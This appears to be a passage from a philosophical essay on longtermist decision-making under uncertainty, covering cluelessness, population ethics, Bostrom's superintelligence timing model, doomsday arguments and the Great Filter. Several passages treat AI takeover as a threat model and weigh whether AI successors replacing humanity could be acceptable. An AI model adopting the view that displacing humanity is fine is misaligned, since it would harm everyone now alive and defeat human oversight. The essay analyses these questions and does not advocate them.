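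The far future matters again once Clancy allows for the end of civilisation. The yearly extinction risk implied by the experts' forecasts is 140 times that implied by the superforecasters'. With the experts' figures, faster science does more harm than good in one version of the model if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. The future would have to be worth vastly more for this to hold with the superforecasters' figures. The cut-off therefore helps with policies whose distant effects fade or cancel in expectation, but not with a choice that may determine whether there is a distant future.

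It helps Ruth even less, because her news is about the transformation itself. If she counts nothing that happens after T arrives, she gives every row of her table the same value. She still does not learn what to expect, although this may be a sensible way to plan a research budget.

In *Axiological Cluelessness*, a preprint that no journal has yet reviewed, Kruus (2025) considers someone who knows nothing about the distant future. For this person, the total value of the long-run future is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its expected value is zero. Kruus supports the premise of ignorance with evidence about forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied political and economic experts for 20 years and found that their accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict history because it depends on future knowledge,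 and anyone who could predict that knowledge would already have it.

This evidence gives Ruth good reason to distrust detailed predictions, but it does not make good and bad futures symmetrical. People generally try to make their descendants happy, and some rulers have tried to keep power forever, so her evidence for good futures and for bad ones is unequal and incomplete. A clueless person is also not entitled to hold an expected value of exactly zero, because that is a definite expectation.

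### When no expected value exists

Ruth may be unable to calculate an expected value even if she has precise probabilities for everything. Infinite futures cause this problem, but Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, shows that it can also arise when every possible future has a finite value. The simplest illustration is the Pasadena game. Someone tosses a coin until it first lands heads. If this happens on toss n, the outcome is worth 2ⁿ/n, counted as a gain when n is odd and a loss when n is even. Multiplying each outcome by its probability, 1/2ⁿ, gives

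1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

When the terms are added in this order, their sum approaches about 0.69. If each positive term is followed by two negative ones, the sum approaches about 0.35, and other orders can produce any total. The game has no single expected value, because the definition of expected value does not specify an order.

Wilkinson argues that the real future may behave in a similar way. Suppose civilisation spreads into clusters so far apart that a disaster in one cannot reach the others. Each cluster may die out or settle a new one, and the average year of a cluster's existence may be good or bad. Wilkinson approximates the probability density of a future with total value v by

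p(v) = a / (b + |v|^1.5)

where a and b are positive constants. Very large values are unlikely, but their probability falls too slowly to offset their size. If Ruth adds up the contributions of good futures worth up to some limit, raising the limit a hundredfold makes the total about ten times as large, and it never levels off. The bad futures do the same in the other direction. Her expected value is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

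In this model, futures are finite but have no defined expectation only when clusters reproduce exactly as fast as they die out. If they die out faster, the expected value is finite. If they reproduce faster, they might never all die out, which brings back the infinite values that Wilkinson set aside. But Ruth cannot rule out the troublesome cases, and any positive probability of them, even one in a billion, makes her overall expectation undefined and the totals of 29.5 and 12.4 in her table meaningless.

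One solution is to give extreme values less weight, for example by replacing a future's value with its cube root. Wilkinson prefers to keep the values and change the calculation. His method ignores an equal, small probability at the best and worst ends of the distribution, calculates the expected value of the rest, and then takes the limit as that probability shrinks to zero. If good and bad futures are exactly symmetric, the answer is zero, as it should be. In other cases, he compares two prospects by applying the same trimming to the difference between them.

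The repaired theory can rank many prospects that ordinary expected value cannot, but it has an extreme consequence. If good futures are more likely than bad ones of the same size, any increase in humanity's chance of reaching them, however small, is worth more than any finite benefit to people alive today. T's effect on that chance, which Ruth is clueless about, would therefore decide whether the news is good.

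### Whether a precise expectation is unavoidable

A critic can answer that Ruth will need probabilities as soon as she has to act. Greaves considers a sceptic who says that a rational person simply settles on precise probabilities by whatever means and calculates expected values from them. If Ruth votes to block T because of its long-run effects, and T causes the whole difference between her two totals, she is acting as though the chance of the vast bad future were above 13.55%.

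The philosopher Adam Elga uses a pair of bets to argue against refusing to settle on a single probability. Suppose Ruth is offered a bet that wins $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and then a second bet with the results reversed. Taking both guarantees her $5. But if her probability for the claim ranges from 30% to 70%, the maximality rule lets her refuse each bet in turn and give up that guaranteed $5. Mogensen accepts that this is a real drawback, but still treats the rule as a candidate because the alternatives have drawbacks too.

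These are good objections to the maximality rule, but Ruth still lacks the missing probability. She can vote because the law requires her to, just as she can choose between two jobs without knowing which would make her happier. *Should you go with your best guess* argues that the usual arguments for determinate beliefs fail, and that people may have no reason to consider most attempts to help the far future good, bad or exactly neutral in expectation.

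Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, makes a more troubling objection. People adopt ranges because any single probability seems arbitrary, but the ends of a range are arbitrary too. If the top of Ruth's range is 13%, the news is definitely good, but if it is 14%, she is clueless. Her evidence can hardly justify such a fine distinction. Carr recommends using precise probabilities while allowing for uncertainty about what the evidence supports. Ruth could then say that 5% is probably the right figure but 20% might be, and average over them. The average would give her a definite expectation, although a small change in the weights could reverse it.

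Arguments for cluelessness may also undermine ordinary decisions that seem reasonable. Halstead (2019), in a comment on *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, writes that similar arguments apply to his own interests, yet he will not wander blindly into the road outside his hotel. That case is easy, because being hit by a car is clearly worse than waiting. Greaves gives better examples, such as choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children, where the reasons on each side differ in kind and are hard to weigh. Most people make such decisions without feeling paralysed, and she suggests that the worry about charity either is excessive or has some other source.

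Declining to revise is also a judgement. If Ruth keeps her expectation at exactly 20.95, she is claiming that T makes no difference on balance, and that claim needs evidence as much as any other. A clueless person avoids this by replacing the single number with a range, but she still has to defend the range's width. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* adds that finding a question difficult is very different from concluding that nobody could ever reach a reasonable answer to it. Ruth can fairly say that she does not yet know whether the news is good, but to say that nobody could find out, she would have to know in advance that no study of how tyrannies fall, or of whom machines obey, could bring the top of her range below 13.55%.

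## How the verdict depends on which futures are valued

Suppose research did settle the probabilities, and Ruth and all her friends accept the figures in her original table. With T, they expect a 20% chance of catastrophe, a 45% chance of modest long survival, a 30% chance of a vast good future and a 5% chance of a vast bad one. Without T, the chances are 10%, 84%, 5% and 1%, respectively. They can still disagree about whether the news is good, because they may value the four outcomes differently.

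The table below shows four ways of valuing the possible futures. The "Values" column gives the values of catastrophe, modest survival, the vast good future and the vast bad future, in that order. Everyone has a 50% prior for T.

| What the person thinks | Values | Future with T | Future without T | News value of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's original view | 0, 10, 100, −100 | 29.5 | 12.4 | +8.55 |
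| Only avoiding catastrophe matters | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.05 |
| Vast bad futures weigh ten times as much | 0, 10, 100, −1,000 | −15.5 | 3.4 | −9.45 |
| Expansion brings no net good even when it seems to go well | 0, 10, 0, −100 | −0.5 | 7.4 | −3.95 |

Someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe gives a splendid future and a permanent tyranny the same score. T lowers the chance of survival from 90% to 80%, so for them the news is bad however good the surviving futures are. Anyone who judges T purely by its probability of causing extinction is relying on this view, though few people would accept it once they saw that it counts the tyranny as a success.

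Ruth's original scoring is closer to the total view, on which the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. A consistent total view would probably score her vast futures much further apart. MacAskill (2025) notes in *Better Futures* that a galaxy of flourishing lives could be billions of times more valuable than a future confined to the solar system. If the two vast futures are worth plus and minus one billion, modest survival hardly affects the result. T adds 25 percentage points to the chance of the good one and 4 to the chance of the bad one, so the news is worth about 105 million.

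The same vast future would have a very different value under other theories of population ethics. Critical-level views subtract a fixed threshold from the wellbeing in each life before adding the lives together, so a life below the threshold lowers the total. On such a view, a civilisation of happy digital minds that each run for an hour and then shut down could have negative value, because each life might contain too little wellbeing to reach the threshold.

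### Giving suffering more weight

The essayist Brian Tomasik prioritizes preventing extreme suffering, and argues that settling space would probably increase the total amount of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, works to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Neither is committed to counting the vast bad future exactly ten times as much as the vast good one, but with Ruth's probabilities, any weight above about 5.3 makes T bad news.

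In draft work, MacAskill estimates that, after allowing for moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering should get roughly 4 to 10 times the weight of goods such as happiness. If Ruth applied this range to her two vast futures, the news would be worth +2.55 at a weight of 4 and −9.45 at a weight of 10.

He still suspects that pursuing very good futures deserves more effort than preventing terrible ones, though he is far from certain. One of his reasons is that people will probably miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad things. Another is that s-risks are hard to reduce. Only the first of these bears on Ruth's news, because it implies that the vast bad future is unlikely. A danger is still bad news if it is hard to reduce.

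A weight of ten has the awkward consequence that the future with T is worth −15.5, which is worse than extinction, even though it has a 75% chance of being modest or very good. A defender can answer that few people would accept a 5% chance of lifelong torture in return for a good chance of great wealth. The strictest suffering-focused views, on which no amount of happiness can make up for suffering, are harder to accept. They imply that an empty world is better than almost any populated one, and that the extra risk of extinction from T could count in T's favour.

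Jacy Reese Anthis, a sociologist who studies the moral status of animals and digital minds, doubts that human expansion is good on balance. People's treatment of animals gives this doubt some support. MacAskill observes that farming gives tens of billions of animals miserable lives every year, and that their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. If such hidden suffering cancelled everything good in the vast good future, the news would be worth −3.95. The vast good future has to be worth more than 31.6 on Ruth's scale for T to be good news.

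A civilisation able to reach other stars could presumably make food without animals, so the comparison with farming is imperfect. But its members might own digital minds as companies now own software, and treat them much worse than they could. Anthis's doubt is therefore partly about facts, and Ruth could reduce it by learning how the settlers would treat minds that had no power over them.

### Whether AI successors count

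Ruth gives every catastrophe a value of zero. This seems wrong if AI systems replace humanity and go on to lead good lives. The roboticist Hans Moravec called such machines "mind children" in 1988, and some people today would welcome them as heirs. MacAskill allows for this by defining extinction as humanity dying out without a morally valuable successor.

Suppose half of the catastrophes with T leave a flourishing civilisation of AI systems, while catastrophes without T, such as engineered plagues, leave nothing. The chance that some worthwhile civilisation survives is then 90% with or without T, so the news becomes neutral for someone who cares only about survival. On Ruth's original scoring, giving the AI civilisation a value of 50 would raise the value of the news from 8.55 to 11.05.

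One reply is that the successors might not be conscious. A galaxy full of unconscious machines would contain no enjoyment or suffering. Even conscious successors might spend their time on things of little value. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. A machine designed for constant bliss would have an excellent life if only pleasure matters, but an almost worthless one if a good life also requires friendship and knowledge.

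Another reply is that an AI takeover that killed eight billion people would wrong them, however well the AI systems lived afterwards. Some people think that human values have a special importance that no machine civilisation could inherit. MacAskill points out that on this view even a peaceful handover might lose almost everything worthwhile, for example if digital minds received the vote and soon outnumbered human voters.

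Defenders of AI successors can answer that nobody can guarantee what human descendants will value in 10,000 years either, and that it would be strange if only beings made of flesh mattered. They are right that it is hard to justify valuing every possible successor at zero. But Ruth would need evidence about what such systems feel and want before giving them the 50 points above. If the systems suffered, she would have to move part of her catastrophe row into the vast bad future.

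### Counting only people now alive

If only people now alive matter, the calculation excludes later generations and AI successors. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates what follows from this person-affecting perspective. He assumes that people today have 40 years left on average, because global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. He also assumes that if superintelligence succeeds, medicine will keep everyone as safe from death as a healthy 20-year-old is today. Their yearly risk of death is about 0.07%, which corresponds to a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

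Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching it now, rather than never, raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97.1%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33.3%. Ruth's 20% is below both limits, so someone who goes by the life expectancy of people now alive should welcome T. A friend who accepts the same probabilities but cares only about the survival of civilisation should regret it.

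Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and most of them would have liked to live longer in good health. On this view, people of different ages should react differently. Suppose T would add 20 years to anyone's life. A 20-year-old with 60 years left gains on average only if the risk of death is below 25%, while an 80-year-old with eight years left gains if it is below about 71%.

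These limits fall sharply for people who care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, most of the extra centuries count for almost nothing, and the limit of 97.1% drops to about 44%. Bostrom also considers how long to delay a launch if safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The table gives the best delay in three cases for people now alive.

| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year | Risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year | Risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year |
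|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | No delay |
| 3% yearly discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| 3% discount, and life is twice as good after the launch | No delay | 6.7 years | No delay |
| The same, with moderate risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Risk aversion here means that an extra decade matters more to someone who would otherwise die at 30 than to someone who would otherwise live past a thousand. Risk aversion lengthens the delay, but usually by much less than a change in the starting risk does. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until people could launch superintelligence and then pausing briefly, because researchers would learn most from studying the actual system. He stresses that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

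### Objections to the timing paper

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom chose to publish the calculation that ignores future people and postpone the one that includes them. He also argues that people want more than their own wellbeing, and that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. Haggstrom would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a risk. Consent matters less for Ruth, who has only heard that T is coming, than for someone deciding whether to launch it.

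Haggstrom expects most people to reject even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, but he cites no survey. An online commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points to evidence that most people are not especially concerned about extinction. In a study by Schubert and colleagues, participants who were asked the question most directly did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Neither Haggstrom's guess nor the study shows how people would weigh a much longer life against the end of humanity, and Bostrom's calculation depends on that tradeoff.

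Jan Kulveit, another commenter, lists things people want that years of life do not measure, such as for their children to be happy, the world to continue, and life to remain understandable. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, but he thinks its effects roughly cancel, because grandparents may favour delay for the sake of their grandchildren while grandchildren may favour speed for the sake of their grandparents. That argument does not cover the wish for humanity to continue after everyone now alive is dead.

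One reader reran Bostrom's basic model to see how much a little concern for later generations would matter. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people acting only for themselves would wait eight months and expect to live about 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect to live about 1,008. Waiting that long would cut the risk of catastrophe from about 19% to about 6%. Across all the cases in the model, the same sacrifice allows a delay of at least four years.

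This result is more damaging to the person-affecting view than the complaint that the view is selfish. Almost everyone cares a little about what happens after they die, and that is enough to lengthen the best delay from months to a decade. The result does not show that T is bad news for people now alive, because they would still expect to live for centuries.

The reader who reran the model also noticed that it treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, provided the survivors live long enough. Most people would find it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. Bostrom replies that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that the risk is acceptable. He adds that killing people selected by lottery may be wrong for reasons that don't apply to letting technology advance.

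The model also leaves out fates worse than death. If T kept people alive under a ruler they could never escape, living 1,400 years would be much worse than living 40. Ruth's 5% chance of a vast bad future therefore matters even to someone who cares only about people already born.

### Surviving and flourishing

Bostrom's calculation ignores later generations, while MacAskill argues that people who do care about them often focus on the wrong part of the problem. He separates Surviving, the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss. He measures value on a scale where extinction is 0 and 1 is the best feasible future, meaning one that goes better than 99.99% of the ways things might turn out.

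MacAskill puts Surviving above 80% and Flourishing below 10%. At exactly 80% and 10%, the future is worth

0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

or 8% of the best feasible future. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the whole risk of catastrophe.

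For Ruth, this means that T's effect on the quality of surviving futures could easily outweigh its effect on survival. T lowers her chance of survival from 90% to 80%. If surviving futures without T are worth 10% of the best feasible one, T is good news as long as it raises that figure above 11.25%. If they are already worth 95%, no improvement could make up for the extra risk. But low Flourishing does not by itself make T good news, because T could lower it further.

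The 10% figure is a judgement, and it may seem far too low to anyone who imagines a rich and peaceful world. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, with great personal freedom, no war, and very little suffering among animals or digital minds. They argue that even this world might miss most of the value that is possible. For example, it might be far too small, or its people might ban whatever turned out to be most valuable.

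One illustration of the problem treats the value of the future as a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. With five factors, a future that scores 0.9 on every one is worth about 0.59. If one of those scores drops to 0.05, the value falls to 0.03. When the five scores are random and independent, the average future is worth about 0.03, or roughly 7% as much as a future at the 99.9th percentile.

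Multiplying the factors assumes that one serious flaw ruins everything. If Ruth averaged them instead, four scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 would give 0.73. MacAskill and Moorhouse support multiplying with the example of a person whose life goes well in every way except for severe depression. The example is a good reason to think some factors multiply, but a happy and free society with little diversity does not seem nearly worthless to most people.

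The verdict also depends on how value is defined. Giving common-sense utopia a score below 0.5 implies that a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction is better than that utopia for certain. Many people would refuse the gamble. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that someone could think the gamble has better prospects and still think it wrong to impose it on others. But someone who doubts that it has better prospects should give common-sense utopia a higher score, and so worry more about survival.

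MacAskill's main doubt is whether anyone can do much to improve Flourishing. That doubt is a serious problem for his advice about priorities, but Ruth's expectation depends on how good the future will be, whether or not she can improve it.

### When competition sets the outcome

Rivalry could produce a future that nobody wanted, though Ruth and her friends have been comparing futures as if somebody would choose between them. Suppose two groups of settlers start out equal in size. One spends part of its wealth on good lives, while the other spends everything on expansion and so grows 1% faster per century. After 1,000 centuries, the expanding group is about 21,000 times as large, even if nearly everyone at the start preferred the first group's way of life.

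MacAskill warns that if people can claim resources in space by getting there first, a few of the most aggressive might end up with almost everything. Settled star systems may be easy to defend, so the first settlers could lock in their control permanently without having any plan for the future. He and Moorhouse also see no reason why people with better moral views would be more likely to win a contest of force.

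The quality of a competitive future depends on whether minds with good lives are also good at competing. They may be, since pleasure and curiosity probably evolved because they helped animals survive. But if a digital worker that feels nothing could do the same job more cheaply, competition would favour it. Someone who expects strong competition should therefore give less weight to people's good intentions when judging how T will turn out.

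A single authority could stop the race, but it might also lock in the wrong values. MacAskill points out that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies with practices such as slavery or the subjugation of women, and that even the victims often did not see them as wrong. If an ancient empire had been able to make its values permanent, it would probably have locked in some of these practices.

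MacAskill's alternative is "viatopia", a society that can guide itself towards a near-best future without deciding in advance what that future is. Existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would reflect carefully before making major decisions. T would be much better news if it led to viatopia than if it led straight to a permanent settlement, even one that Ruth now finds attractive. But a society can keep its options open only if it can restrain anyone who tries to close them, so viatopia would need some of the same power that makes a world authority dangerous.

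### Combining values that disagree

Ruth may not be sure which of these values are right. A common approach is to treat moral views like uncertain facts. She multiplies the news value of T on each view by her confidence in that view, and adds the results. Following only the view she finds most plausible would ignore how much might be at stake if another view is correct.

Suppose she is evenly divided between her original scoring and a suffering-focused one that gives vast bad futures ten times the weight. The news is worth +8.55 on the first and −9.45 on the second, so the average is −0.45 and T is slightly bad news. But she could divide every suffering-focused value by ten, giving 0, 1, 10 and −100, without changing any of that view's preferences, even between gambles. The news would then be worth −0.945 on that view and the average would be +3.80, making T good news.

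Under the original numbers, suffering matters ten times as much as Ruth had thought, while under the new ones, happiness matters a tenth as much. Someone certain of the suffering-focused view doesn't have to choose between these descriptions, but Ruth does because she is comparing that view with another. Her choice determines whether the news is good.

The same problem affects the view that only avoiding catastrophe matters. Its news value of −0.05 looks negligible beside +8.55 only because its scale runs from 0 to 1. If survival were worth 100 instead of 1, the news would be worth −5.

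One solution is to rescale every view so that its best and worst outcomes are the same distance apart. Ruth's original scoring spans 200 points and the suffering-focused one spans 1,100, so after rescaling the news is worth about +0.043 on the first and −0.009 on the second. The news is good if she is evenly divided between these two views, but slightly bad if she is evenly divided between her original scoring and the view that only catastrophe matters, on which the news is worth −0.05.

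This method gives each view equal influence, but it cannot represent the belief, held by many suffering-focused people, that more is at stake than other views imply. Its results also depend on which outcomes Ruth lists. Adding an even worse future with a probability of zero could widen one view's range and reduce its influence, although her expectations would be the same.

In a reply to critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the person-affecting view as one possible caucus in a "moral parliament", where each view has delegates in proportion to its plausibility and the delegates bargain over what to do. Based on the reader's recalculation, they might agree that people now alive should give up a tenth of their expected lifespan so that later generations face a risk of 6% instead of 19%.

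Bargaining works best when the delegates have a decision to make. Ruth has only received news, so the delegates cannot trade over whether T's arrival is welcome. She can say that it is good news by some of her values and bad news by others. If she wants a single answer, she has to choose a common scale for those values and defend it.

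## Whether our own place in history is evidence

Ruth's probabilities may not account for her own place in history. If T leads to a vast future, almost everyone who ever lives will be born after her, so her position is unusually early. If civilisation ends soon or stays small, her position is much more ordinary. Some philosophers think she should doubt the vast future because it would make her so unusual, and the same suspicion lies behind MacAskill's low prior for living at the hinge of history. If they are right, news that a huge future is possible is also a reason to doubt that people will reach it.

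### Counting observers

An *observer selection effect* is a bias in evidence that arises because only some situations contain anyone to observe them. *Where Are They?* (Bostrom, 2008) gives the example of intelligent life on Earth. The fact that intelligence arose on the one planet people have studied closely doesn't show that it arose on many others. Everyone who asks how common intelligent life is lives on a planet where it arose, whether such planets are common or unique.

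Philosophers mostly use one of two rules for reasoning about such evidence. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, a person reasons as if she were a random member of her reference class, the set of observers she might have been. Under the *self-indication assumption*, she takes her own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses with many observers over those with few.

*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) compares the two rules with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin, creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and puts each person in a numbered room. Ruth knows this and finds that her room is one of the first ten. Under self-sampling, she starts out thinking heads and tails equally likely. A room number that low is certain if the coin landed heads but has only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so she should now be 99%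 confident of heads. Under self-indication, she starts out thinking tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because a hundred times as many people would exist. Her low room number cancels that advantage, so she ends up 50% confident of heads.

### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie treated a person's place in history like the room number. In Olum's version, about 60 billion people have been born so far, and the eventual total will be either 200 billion, if a disaster comes fairly soon, or 200 trillion.

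1. Before considering her own position, Ruth gives the short future a probability of, say, 1%.
2. She treats herself as a random member of the human race. Her chance of being roughly the 60-billionth person is 1 in 200 billion if the future is short, and 1 in 200 trillion if it is long.
3. Her position is therefore a thousand times as probable if the future is short, which is a Bayes factor of 1,000.
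4. Her odds on a short future go from 1:99 to 1,000:99, a probability of about 91%.

If she had started at 50%, she would now be at 99.9%.

The same reasoning reverses the conclusion from Ruth's original table. If each vast future contains a thousand times as many people as either of the other outcomes, she divides the probabilities of the vast futures by 1,000 and rescales the rest. The future with T is then worth about 7.0 and the future without it about 8.9. T's potential benefit now adds almost nothing, but its extra risk of catastrophe remains, so the news is bad.

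### Universal Doomsday

If the universe contains many civilisations, a random observer is much more likely to belong to a given large civilisation than to a given small one, which cancels the evidence from being early. But a weaker form of the argument still holds. If most civilisations became large, most observers would live late in the history of a large one, and Ruth does not. This is evidence that most civilisations stay small, and her civilisation is probably typical.

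Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, work out how strong this evidence is. Let f be the share of civilisations that become long-lived, and let R be the population of a long-lived civilisation divided by that of a short-lived one. The chance that a random observer finds herself as early as Ruth is

1 / (1 + f(R − 1))

Suppose Ruth starts with a uniform prior on f, so that before considering her position she gives her own civilisation a 50% chance of becoming long-lived. To update, she weights each value of f by the expression above and takes the average:

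P(long-lived) = ∫ f / (1 + f(R − 1)) df ÷ ∫ 1 / (1 + f(R − 1)) df

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The bottom integral equals ln R / (R − 1), where ln is the natural logarithm. The top one equals (1 − ln R / (R − 1)) / (R − 1). Dividing gives the formula that Gerig and colleagues report:

P(long-lived) = 1/ln R − 1/(R − 1)

The table compares this with the original doomsday argument, starting from the same 50%. The last column gives the expected total population of Ruth's civilisation, (R − 1)/ln R, as a multiple of a short-lived civilisation's total population.

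| R | Chance of long life, original argument | Chance of long life, many civilisations | Expected population, many civilisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 | 14% | 145 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 7% | 72,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 5% | 48 million |

Suppose Ruth had thought that a successful civilisation could grow a thousand times as large as a failed one, and because of T she now believes the figure is a billion. Her chance of belonging to a successful civilisation falls from 14% to 5%, but her civilisation's expected population rises more than 300,000-fold. The news is bad if she cares only about whether civilisation gets through its dangers, but excellent if she adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live and expects those lives to be good. In the original argument, the expected population never exceeds that of two short-lived civilisations, however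 large R becomes, so the higher figure is worth almost nothing even if she values total wellbeing.

These figures depend heavily on the prior. The chance drops as R grows because a uniform prior allows for values of f very close to zero, and Ruth's position raises the probability of those values most. If she were sure that at least a tenth of civilisations succeed, her estimate would fall only from 55% to about 39%, and further increases in R would hardly affect it. Several independent threats make the drop much larger. With three threats, a uniform prior on the fraction of civilisations that survive each, and R at a billion, the chance of success falls from 12.5% to about 0.07%. Uncertainty about the number of threats can reduce it even further. In one case that Gerig and colleagues consider, half of all civilisations survive each threat, and Ruth expects three threats but thinks there could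 be many more. By their formula, her chance of success is 40% before she considers her position and about 4 in a million afterwards.

### How self-indication restores the prior

Self-indication removes all of these reductions. In Olum's example, the long future contains a thousand times as many people, so Ruth's existence multiplies its odds by a thousand. Her early position then divides them by a thousand, which returns her to the 1% she started with. In the model with many civilisations, she weights each value of f by the average number of observers per civilisation, which is proportional to 1 + f(R − 1). This cancels the expression she had divided by, and her chance of success returns to 50%. The future in her original table is again worth 29.5 with T and 12.4 without it.

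Olum supports self-indication by asking how God chose the people in the rooms. If an experimenter draws subjects at random from a large pool, being chosen is evidence that the experiment needed a thousand people rather than ten. But if Ruth was guaranteed a place, she learns nothing about the size of the group from being chosen. The doomsday argument implicitly assumes that Ruth was guaranteed to exist, and Olum sees no reason for that assumption. At most ten people could be guaranteed a place whichever group was created, so nearly everyone in the large group would be wrong to assume that they were.

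Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, disputes the cancellation. He argues that favouring universes with more observers in total does not change how many people one should expect in this particular civilisation. His version of the argument gives the same global catastrophic risk under both assumptions, about 0.2% a year, or about 18% over the coming century. Gerig and colleagues do not accept that the argument has any such effect under self-indication, although they disagree among themselves about whether to adopt self-indication.

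### The Great Filter

The apparent emptiness of space is separate evidence about whether civilisations succeed. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) argues that some descendants of a technological species would eventually spread to other stars, even if most preferred to stay at home, and that their engineering would be visible from far away. Nobody has seen any such engineering, so something must stop nearly all dead matter from developing into a civilisation that spreads. Hanson calls this the Great Filter.

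Hanson lists nine stages, including the right star system, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, animals that use tools, humanity's present stage and the colonisation of space. At least one transition between them must be very improbable. If the improbable ones are behind humanity, we have been very lucky and may have a great future. If they are ahead, almost every civilisation like ours fails. Hanson shows that the whole filter could consist of eleven steps with an average success rate of 1% each, for a combined chance of 1 in 10²². Bostrom puts the number of stars in the observable universe at about 10²².

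The fossil record is little help in working out which steps were hard. Hanson imagines someone who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks have expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where she opens them all within the hour, the last two take an average of 0.24 hours each, although one is ten times harder than the other. Similarly, on a planet that has produced intelligent life, the hard steps will have taken similar amounts of time, no matter how hard each one was.

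This is why Bostrom hopes that space probes will find no life on Mars. If life had started independently on two planets in one solar system, the origin of life would be very unlikely to be the improbable step, so more of the filter would probably lie ahead of us. Fossils of a complex animal would be worse, because they would rule out more of the past steps as the improbable one.

Bostrom says that a technology can be the filter only if virtually all advanced civilisations discover it and almost none survive the discovery. An invention that destroyed half of them would account for a factor of only two out of 10²², and the 20% risk of catastrophe in Ruth's table would account for even less. The silent sky is therefore no reason to raise her estimate from 20% to 30%, but it might be a reason to give more weight to the possibility that T destroys practically everyone who builds it. A collapse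 from which people recover in a thousand years would not explain the silence either, because many planets are billions of years older than Earth.

### Why self-indication puts the filter ahead

Self-indication protects Ruth from the doomsday argument but makes the Great Filter more threatening. *SIA doomsday* (Grace 2010) shows this with three equally likely worlds, each with three planets and three stages of life. In each world, only one planet reaches the last stage, and humanity is at the middle stage.

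| Where the filter is | Planets at the early, middle and late stages | Total inhabited stages | Weight after learning that we are at the middle stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the early stage | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Between early and middle | 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Between middle and late | 3, 3, 1 | 7 | 3 |

The fact that she exists favours the three worlds in the ratio 3:5:7. Learning that she is at the middle stage changes the ratio to 1:1:3, so the probability that the filter is still ahead rises from an initial one third to 60%. With billions of planets instead of three, it would rise almost to certainty.

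The two results are consistent because self-indication favours worlds with more people in Ruth's exact position. It therefore favours a late filter, which allows more planets to reach her stage, but not a long human future, which adds people after her but none at her own place in the order of births. One reply, *SIA won't doom you*, objects that filter arguments depend on time, because people know roughly how old the galaxy is. Grace's model leaves this out.

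What a technology can do may also matter. Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, quotes an example from Olson and Ord. Suppose a person hears two equally convincing lectures, one implying that civilisations can expand at only a tenth of the speed of light and the other at nine tenths. Slow expansion leaves room for about a thousand times as many young civilisations, so under self-indication she should be 99.9% sure that expansion is slow. By the same reasoning, if Ruth heard that T made fast starships possible, she would have to disbelieve it unless the engineering evidence were extremely strong.

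### AI as the filter

Some astronomers have proposed advanced AI as the filter. Michael Garrett suggests that civilisations develop it before they settle a second planet, and that it then destroys or destabilises them.

A takeover by AI is a poor candidate for the filter, however, because the AI could itself spread through space. Karnofsky, in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, points out that an AI which wiped out humanity could build its own technology and expand through the galaxy. Its solar collectors would be as visible as any other civilization's. Hanson suggested in 1998 that the fastest colonists might be self-reproducing machine intelligences weighing less than a kilogram. More generally, *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) treats any filter that comes after self-replicating probes as irrelevant to the silence.

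*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) considers whether AI might make civilisations too rational to expand for prestige or romance. The paper's answer is that what is rational depends on a system's goals, and a system with the goal of getting more energy would have an obvious reason to expand. For AI takeovers to explain why we see no signs of other civilisations, nearly all such systems would have to destroy their makers and then stay where they were or break down. AI that only helped someone engineer a plague is a better explanation, because the plague might leave nothing capable of building a spacecraft.

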